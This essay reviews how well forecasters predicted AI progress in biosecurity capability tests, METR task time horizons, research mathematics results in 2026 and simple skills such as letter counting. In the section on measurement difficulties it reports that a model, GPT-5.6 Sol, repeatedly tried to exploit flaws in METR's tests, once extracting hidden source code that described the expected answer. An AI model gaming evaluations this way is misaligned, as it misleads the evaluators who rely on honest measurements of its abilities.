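Biology experts underestimated AI by more. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions about fixing problems with laboratory experiments, drawn from virologists' own work. SecureBio, which developed the test, had virologists answer questions in the areas they knew best.

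In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to reach this level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, months after the survey and at least five years ahead of the forecast. The researchers think AI had probably also reached another capability in the survey, answering long written questions relevant to biological threats.

Part of the error was about what models could already do. SecureBio found that models had begun to outperform human virologists on the test as early as February 2024, though presumably this meant typical virologists and not the best team. Respondents who did not know this would have started their forecasts from far too low a level, and better extrapolation would not have helped them. Running the test on existing models before asking for forecasts might have prevented much of the error.

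The date mattered because the experts thought this capability was dangerous. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the top team.

### A trial with novices

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about what AI would help people do in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some without their usual biological safeguards. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

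| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two results is not statistically significant, and the trial had too few successes to detect a modest benefit. But the trial was large enough to show that the forecasts were wrong. If the true success rate for the group with language models had been 27%, about 20 people in it would have finished, but only about four did.

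The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, whereas in the 2022 tournament the experts had been more accurate about AI. Parry and colleagues caution that this is a single, noisy result. The virologists also overestimated the novices who had no AI help, so they were partly wrong about how easily beginners learn laboratory work.

The trial also makes the change in OpenAI's risk level harder to interpret. It tested models from mid-2025, which predate GPT-5.2, so models may really have improved in between. But o3 had already matched top virologists on written questions by April, and access to language models that summer did not measurably help beginners with lab work. Someone could have forecast the virology score correctly and still been badly wrong about the trial's result.

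## Forecasts of how long a task AI agents can complete

A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so anyone who extends a rising score has to guess where it will level off. METR's time horizon, which AI 2027 also forecast, has no such ceiling because a task can always be longer. That makes its trend easy to extrapolate, but the measurements become less reliable as the tasks get longer.

### How METR computes a time horizon

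METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times.

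METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, in which success becomes less likely as the logarithm of task length increases. One way to write it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the task length at which $p$ is 50%, and $\beta$ sets how quickly $p$ falls as $t$ increases. The 80% horizon, the task length at which $p$ is 80%, is $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. For example, a hypothetical agent with $h$ of 4 hours and $\beta$ of 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour.

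METR (2026) cautioned in January that the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on long tasks affect its shape on short ones. Suppose the agent in the example improves only on very long tasks, and the best fit changes to an $h$ of 5 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.8. Its 80% horizon falls from 60 minutes to 53, even though it did not get worse at any task.

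A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

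METR designs the tasks to be self-contained, so the human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who already knows the project. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than as one long task.

### From seven months to less than four

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizons of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the results carried over to real software work, the trend implied that within five years AI systems would automate many tasks that take a person a month. A month is about 167 working hours, or about 200 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. Reaching it would take 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years at seven months each.

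The paper also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. The evidence was thin. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, only six data points supported a doubling time of three to five months. In the August 2025 post, Greenblatt judged progress only somewhat faster than before and put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Under the very fast progress that Greenblatt had considered possible, AI agents might have been able to complete 8-hour tasks by then, but GPT-5, released that month, fell far short.

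In early 2026 METR released a revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. On these tasks, the time horizon doubled about every four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about every three months for those from 2025 alone. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. One of its projections returned to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026.

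That slowdown had not appeared by November. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

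The following measurements trace the rise. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from *How to game the METR plot*.

| Model | When METR reported it | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
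| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | |

The choice of doubling time makes a large difference within a single year. Starting from the 4 hours 49 minutes of Opus 4.5, the trends give these forecasts:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 39 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 49 hours |
| 3 months | 16 times | 77 hours |

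Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so the update a year later allows a rough check, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. If a working week is 40 hours, the four-month trend was almost exactly right and the seven-month trend was too low by a factor of 2.5. The 3.6-month trend doesn't count as a forecast, because METR estimated it after the fact. A forecaster in early 2026 could have chosen the four-month trend, but had about as much reason to choose the three-month trend, which was too high by a factor of nearly two.

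### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, whose benchmark forecasts for 2025 had mostly been too high, predicted on January 14, 2026 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. This was a median forecast, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the figure a little because recent growth might have been faster.

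By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. One more doubling in the remaining ten months would be enough to reach the forecast's median. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, now guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

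The measurement alone was weak grounds for such a large revision, because the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, was barely above the central estimate for Opus 4.5. Cotra didn't take the exact number literally and gave more weight to results on individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of those reliably. Agents had also made progress on some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

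Cotra was right that 24 hours was too low. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model at 40 hours in November implies that the frontier passed 24 hours around the end of August, four months ahead of the forecast date. The same trend would bring the frontier to a little over 50 hours by the end of December, about twice the January median and about half the revised guess of 100 hours.

The revision would then have been no more accurate than the original, but wrong in the other direction. Something similar happened after o3, when survey respondents went from predicting much too little progress on FrontierMath to somewhat too much. A result of 50 hours would be above Cotra's 80th percentile from January. Results should exceed an 80th percentile one time in five, so the January forecast's stated uncertainty was not unreasonable.

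### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, participants forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

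On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That already exceeded the public's median forecast and was within about 10% of the experts'.

The experts' median forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, means one doubling every seven months. This matches the trend that METR published in March 2025, although by the time of the survey there was a good deal of evidence for faster growth. Doubling every 3.6 months would have given about 7.5 hours.

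Part of the problem was that the starting value was out of date for much of the survey. Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview in April, but METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so the published record lagged behind what existing models could do. Even if the record doubled only every seven months, it would rise from 3 hours 6 minutes to more than 3.4 hours in about a month, so the panel's medians were almost certainly too low. How far too low depends on the record at the end of December.

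The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of 8 hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only 1.2 doublings, so the two expert medians imply that horizons would double about once every two and a half to three years after 2026. Medians from separate questions don't have to form one coherent forecast, but the experts evidently expected either a sharp slowdown or particular difficulty in making agents reliable on long tasks.

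The second idea had some support. In comments on *METR Time Horizons*, readers noted that the 50% and 80% horizons had long grown at a similar rate, but the 80% horizons rose more slowly after o3. Opus 4.6 stood out on the 50% graph but fit the existing trend on the 80% graph. One reader thought this meant that noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. The 80% horizon's jump from 1.5 hours to more than 3 with Mythos Preview weakens the case for a lasting slowdown in reliability.

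### Why long horizons are hard to measure

Most tasks in the original suite took people 8 hours or less, as METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model can do most of these, its horizon depends on a small number of long tasks and on how the fitted curve continues beyond them. When METR added Mythos Preview to its graph, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

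The intervals show how imprecise the suite's estimates were. For Opus 4.6, the top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 13 months of progress.

Saturation also makes horizon estimates more sensitive to choices in the analysis. In March, for example, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularization, a part of the fitting procedure that pulls estimates toward moderate values. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

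Cheating by models is another difficulty. METR (2026) reported in June that its measurement of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected such attempts at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. A forecaster predicting this model's time horizon would have needed to know how METR would score them.

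METR's November suite eases the shortage of long tasks by adding ones that METR estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. According to Faisal, this was necessary, but most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. The task lengths are therefore less certain than in the earlier suite.

Even if human times were measured carefully, a tenfold increase in task length might not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the speed-up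 that METR noticed in 2024 may have come from models' horizons passing through the 2-to-30-minute range. That can't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was already above 30 minutes.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, late November 2026) is more reassuring about the trend. It exam

ines the human times, which METR treats as exactly known. These times leave out failed attempts and often rest on only a few successful ones. Counting the failures raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

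The reason is simple arithmetic. If every horizon is too low by the same factor $k$, then

$$\log_2(kh) = \log_2 k + \log_2 h$$

so correcting the error lifts the whole line without changing its slope. An error of 2.3 times amounts to 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the recent pace. Forecasts of when a horizon will be reached therefore suffer much less from bad timings than the horizons themselves do.

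This protection fails if the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons have been growing faster than METR's estimate.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The four models fit the existing results about equally well but disagree strongly about the future. In 2025, METR found that exponential growth fit its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but that comparison covered only AI models up to March of that year.

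Time horizons may stop being useful for very long projects. Cotra points out that most software projects lasting many person-months can be split into smaller pieces, unlike fixing a single bug. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, perhaps some could divide up a much larger project and others could do the parts. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might take a person two months. But it might work for many projects, and then readers could infer little from a forecast of a 100-hour or 1,000-hour horizon about how large a project agents could complete.

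### Naam's objection

The strongest challenge to using these trends comes from data on real work. In November 2026, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had published about how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The AI 2027 scenario's figures were more than 110 times the internal horizon at both companies. Faisal put the internal horizons at about 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI.

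Naam's extrapolations convert models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into estimated, not measured, METR horizons, so any error in the conversion affects the ratio. Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon, 3 hours 6 minutes, is about 12 times the OpenAI figure and 21 times the Google one. The comparison is crude because these are different models tested months apart, but it suggests that a substantial part of Naam's gap may come from the conversion.

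The 80% threshold also exaggerates differences when some tasks are impossible, for example because of a missing file or a contradictory request. In the invented example above, the agent's 50% horizon is 4 hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. If a random tenth of the tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon drops to 30 minutes. If a fifth are, the agent doesn't reach 80% at any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the critics' objections, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has published much less internal data, is far ahead.

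Even so, Naam is right that a METR horizon is a poor estimate of how long a task an agent can handle in an ordinary job. METR itself explains that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's 8 hours of work. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

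METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already found gaps as large as Naam's, with horizons for operating a computer through its screen 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. Agents can also do better than their measured horizons suggest, as they did on the precisely specified projects that Cotra describes.

Naam's argument about growth matters more for forecasting than the size of the gap. If the gap stays at 33-fold, which is about five doublings, and horizons double every 3.6 months, agents would reach a given horizon on real work about 18 months after reaching it on METR's tasks. If horizons grow more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, the delay gets longer every year, and METR's trend becomes a bad guide even to when agents will reach a given horizon on real work.

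In METR's comparison of domains, time horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software tasks, but the horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only once every 20 months.

Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly from June to October 2026 than in the AI 2027 scenario or the extrapolations. Faisal reports that the gap roughly tripled. But METR's trend would raise horizons by a factor of only about 2.2 in four months, so if the gap tripled while the internal horizon rose at all, the projection Naam used was rising faster than METR's trend. Four months of data from one company are also too little to establish a growth rate, especially when staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Naam's claim could well be right, and more months of the same data would test it.

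### Judgement and everyday research

Other evidence from November suggests that measured horizons overstate what agents can do in research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's new tests of judgement. In one, models designed evaluations that METR might use in its own research, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original suite.

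Models did improve on the design task. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". This seems slightly at odds with the finding that no design was useful, but METR may have been rating quality rather than whether its staff would use the result. Two ratings a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

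Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two top scorers on Epoch's capabilities index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the index's leaders correctly and still been wrong about whether they could do Epoch's work to that standard.

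## Forecasts of research-level mathematics

In November 2026, the month of Epoch AI's test, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Forecasters in 2025 had mostly expected a result like this in the 2030s or later.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. The institute offers $1 million for a solution to each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

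### Expectations in 2025

In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the answers of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. The other two groups gave similar figures. The experts disagreed a lot among themselves, with a quarter giving at least 50% for 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less.

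The panel had also forecast scores on FrontierMath, where the record was 19% when the question was written. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a median forecast for the end of 2030 of 75% among experts and 50% among the public. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. The question covered the benchmark's first three tiers but not Tier 4, whose problems can take an expert weeks or months.

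Betting and forecasting sites gave somewhat higher odds on the Millennium problems. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 17 forecasters put the chance of a solution before 2030 at 26.5%, with a median date of December 2035. The question was stricter than LEAP's in one way, because the AI had to work independently. A play-money market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave 31% for 2025 to 2029, while a second market with the same title gave 55% for the same years. The questions were nearly identical, so with a 24-point gap between them, neither forecast deserves much weight. All these odds predate the solutions of 2026.

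### What happened in 2026

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The panel's question was about the easier tiers, but a model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 would almost certainly score above 75% on them, so models probably passed the experts' figure for 2030 more than four years early.

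On September 8 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The proof shows that smooth solutions can break down under a smooth external force, a case the official problem statement includes. OpenAI's agents found the proof in 88 hours, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

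*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports two more announcements on November 20. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, and Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed that it passed several proof checkers.

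Models were also solving less famous problems. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is roughly 230 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. A forecaster asked about one problem on the list would usually have been right to predict that it would stay open.

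In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder looked at the 100 open problems that papers mention most and counted 32 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four. Someone who extended the historical average in June would have predicted zero or one.

### Scoring a forecast of 60% by 2040

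The median expert's 60% for 2040 was not a mistake. It put a solution at more likely than not, and one came. What the 2026 results count against is the timing, which can be worked out from the panel's three figures. If the probability of a solution is $P_1$ by one date and $P_2$ by another date $n$ years later, the average chance per year, given that none has come yet, is

$$r = 1 - \left(\frac{1-P_2}{1-P_1}\right)^{1/n}$$

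| Period | Chance that the first AI solution comes then | Average chance per year, if none has come yet |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to end of 2027 | 10% | about 4% |
| 2028 to 2030 | 10% | about 4% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 40% | about 7% |
| After 2040 or never | 40% | |

Taken at face value, these medians give about a 4% chance of a solution within a year of the survey. OpenAI's solution arrived within that year. One such event would be weak evidence of a bad forecast, but a second Millennium problem was solved ten weeks later, along with dozens of other results, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

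The panel's low figures look even stranger next to the record of unaided mathematicians. People had solved one Millennium problem in 25 years, which suggests a 4% chance of a solution each year. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be 9% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 47% by the end of 2040. Up to 2030, the median expert's forecasts for AI alone were about the same as these figures for all of mathematics. However, a rate based on one success is very uncertain, and the experts may have reached their numbers in some other way.

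There is one good excuse for the low forecasts, which is that the panel's question resolves to "No" unless there is a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. The institute awards a prize only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. For the Poincaré conjecture, this process took more than seven years. Many of the experts with low forecasts cited the two-year rule, and if the institute waits out those two years before reporting anything, the 2027 question will resolve to "No" despite the 2026 proofs. The Riemann proof may take even longer. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it unreadable.

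In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the panel's report, gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Mayland explains that the two-year rule nearly ruled out 2027. If the 2026 solutions count, Mayland's forecast for 2027 is one of the panel's worst, with a Brier score of 0.96 compared with the median expert's 0.81. If they don't, it is one of the best, with a score of almost exactly 0 compared with the median expert's 0.01.

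The rule explains less of the 20% forecast for 2030, since Mayland took it into account and still gave a figure twice as high. The rule does not apply to the FrontierMath forecasts, which were also too low.

### What mathematicians said beforehand

Most remarks by mathematicians contain no probability or date, so they can't be scored. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to say about the Millennium problems, a remark one LEAP expert cited. Fifteen months later OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI before the 2026 proofs that he thought AI's mathematical abilities could stay jagged for a long time, which is compatible with almost any result on a particular problem.

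Other remarks described what AI could do at the time, and readers could easily take them for forecasts. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reasonably cautioned in April that success on Olympiad problems, which have known answers, did not guarantee progress in research. Shortly before the Navier–Stokes result, The Decoder wrote that the hardest problems "remain out of reach", and noted that AI had solved nothing in the two hardest categories of Epoch AI's collection of open problems. This was accurate when published but out of date within weeks.

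By autumn some mathematicians had stopped trying to predict progress. Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026), a September 22 guest post on Terence Tao's blog, that nobody could say where the field would be even three months later. OpenAI's October release included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and the full hypothesis followed six weeks later. The mathematician Tim Santens had thought even the weaker result was "complete science fiction", according to his reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

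### Why the forecasts were too low

In September 2025 the panel had too few data points on research mathematics for anyone to fit a useful curve. AI had just reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, and the best models solved less than 10% of FrontierMath Tier 4. The nearest thing to a record of research results was a public list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but in some cases people had only rediscovered or verified an old solution.

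This excuse is weaker for anyone writing in late summer 2026. In July, an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026), and in August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems.

The panel's written reasons suggest that what experts believed about the problems mattered more. Those with low forecasts wrote that solving a Millennium problem needs "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or an entirely new kind of AI system, so they could set aside the rising benchmark scores as evidence about a different sort of task. One expert wrote that AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy.

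The first half of that remark has held up fairly well. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that a favourite trick of his, and two papers built on it, turned up in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". A person might know only the trick or only the problem, while a model trained on most of the literature has seen both. The expert underestimated how far known techniques could go when a model keeps combining them. It is hard to tell whether the Riemann proof also works this way while nobody can read it.

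Experts who gave high forecasts had stressed that computers can verify mathematics, and they were probably right that this mattered. One sceptic on the panel argued that training a model to surpass human experts requires problems with a reward for success, which nobody had managed to supply at that level. A proof checker can provide that reward for any problem that someone can state precisely, even if nobody knows the answer. It also lets mathematicians accept a proof before they understand it. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof, although no one had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

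Very large runs are a less convincing explanation. The October results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000, so most of the wave came from a better model. Large runs mattered mainly for the hardest problems. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and hardly anyone in 2025 seems to have considered what a company might achieve by spending that much on one problem.

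### Who came close

Demis Hassabis made the closest public forecast. In January 2025, he said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, and might do so within a year or a year and a half, which meant by about July 2026. Reporters later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. The solution came in September 2026, from a different company. Hassabis was predicting his own team's success, so strictly the forecast failed, but as a forecast of when AI would first solve a Millennium problem, it was off by about two months.

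He based the statement on private knowledge of a project already under way, which outsiders could not verify. Mayland called it the biggest influence on the 40% forecast for 2030, and was surprised that other panelists hadn't given it more weight. According to LEAP's summary, experts with high forecasts often cited the statement, while those with low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. Their scepticism was understandable, since many predictions by company heads fail, but this one named a kind of problem and a date, so it deserved more weight than such predictions usually get.

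Yu Bai, an OpenAI researcher, made a vaguer forecast in August 2026 after trying some open questions on the company's Astra model. "This is going to be an avalanche," Bai wrote in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The 372 results followed within about two months. Bai had the advantage of using the model before the public could.

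### From mathematics to other fields

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In the November essay, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change.

Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so settling many conjectures would give them only part of what they want. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and don't much care why. They would gain a great deal from a system that keeps trying ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel also cites METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because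 of its use of AI.

Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He concedes that progress has favoured tasks such as finding counterexamples, but he may be conceding too much. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, and djbinder found that counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI's results than of people's.

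A bigger difficulty is that testing a training method may take a large run, whereas a proof can be checked conclusively with little computation. Gains in a small model can also vanish in a large one, as Meta found with Llama 3. If this happens with many ideas, AI systems doing AI research will need far more computation per result than those doing mathematics, and progress will be slower than Patel's comparison suggests.

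Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, draws a more cautious conclusion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts that chance at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. According to Epoch AI, Erdil considers benchmarks a weaker guide to general ability than people like Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland do, so his longer timelines don't depend on expecting slow benchmark progress. Someone who shares this view can accept every result of 2026 and still expect most jobs to take much longer to automate.

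The results so far give Erdil's view some support. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. Patel also doesn't claim that skill at mathematics carries over to everything, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) calls it naive to think GPT-6 should already be able to automate all white-collar work, because models still lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

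Erdil has also made shorter-term predictions. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

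## Simple skills that arrived late

Long after language models could write programs or do well on a bar exam, they still lacked several skills that are easy for most people. They miscounted the letters in words, got long multiplications wrong, failed to recall facts in reverse, misread clocks and misjudged simple pictures.

Hardly anyone seems to have forecast when models would acquire any one of these skills. People usually predicted them as part of a much broader claim. In 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. An AI that smart should read a clock at least as well as an ordinary person, but in late 2025 the best model read 39% of clock faces correctly, compared with 91% for people, according to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*.

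### Counting the letters in a word

The best-known failure is counting the r's in "strawberry". Language models receive text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed list. To build the list, developers usually start with single characters and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs together most often, so common strings become single tokens.

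According to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024), GPT-4o's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model gets one number for each piece, and the numbers don't show that "raw" contains one r and "berry" two. It has to learn the spelling of each piece from other text, but people seldom write out how a word is spelled.

Models also miscounted letters in words other than "strawberry". *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) tested models on 500 random words with four kinds of question, such as how many letters or how many different letters a word has. All the models struggled, and their accuracy was similar to or lower than on MMLU. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on counting the r's in 7,790 words, and the model got a significant share wrong.

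Tokenisation is only part of the explanation. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) put separators between letters, so that each letter became its own token, and found that accuracy depended heavily on how the text was split. But *CharBench* (2025) found that errors in counting tasks depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the tokeniser split the word. Models therefore seem to have had trouble with counting as well as spelling.

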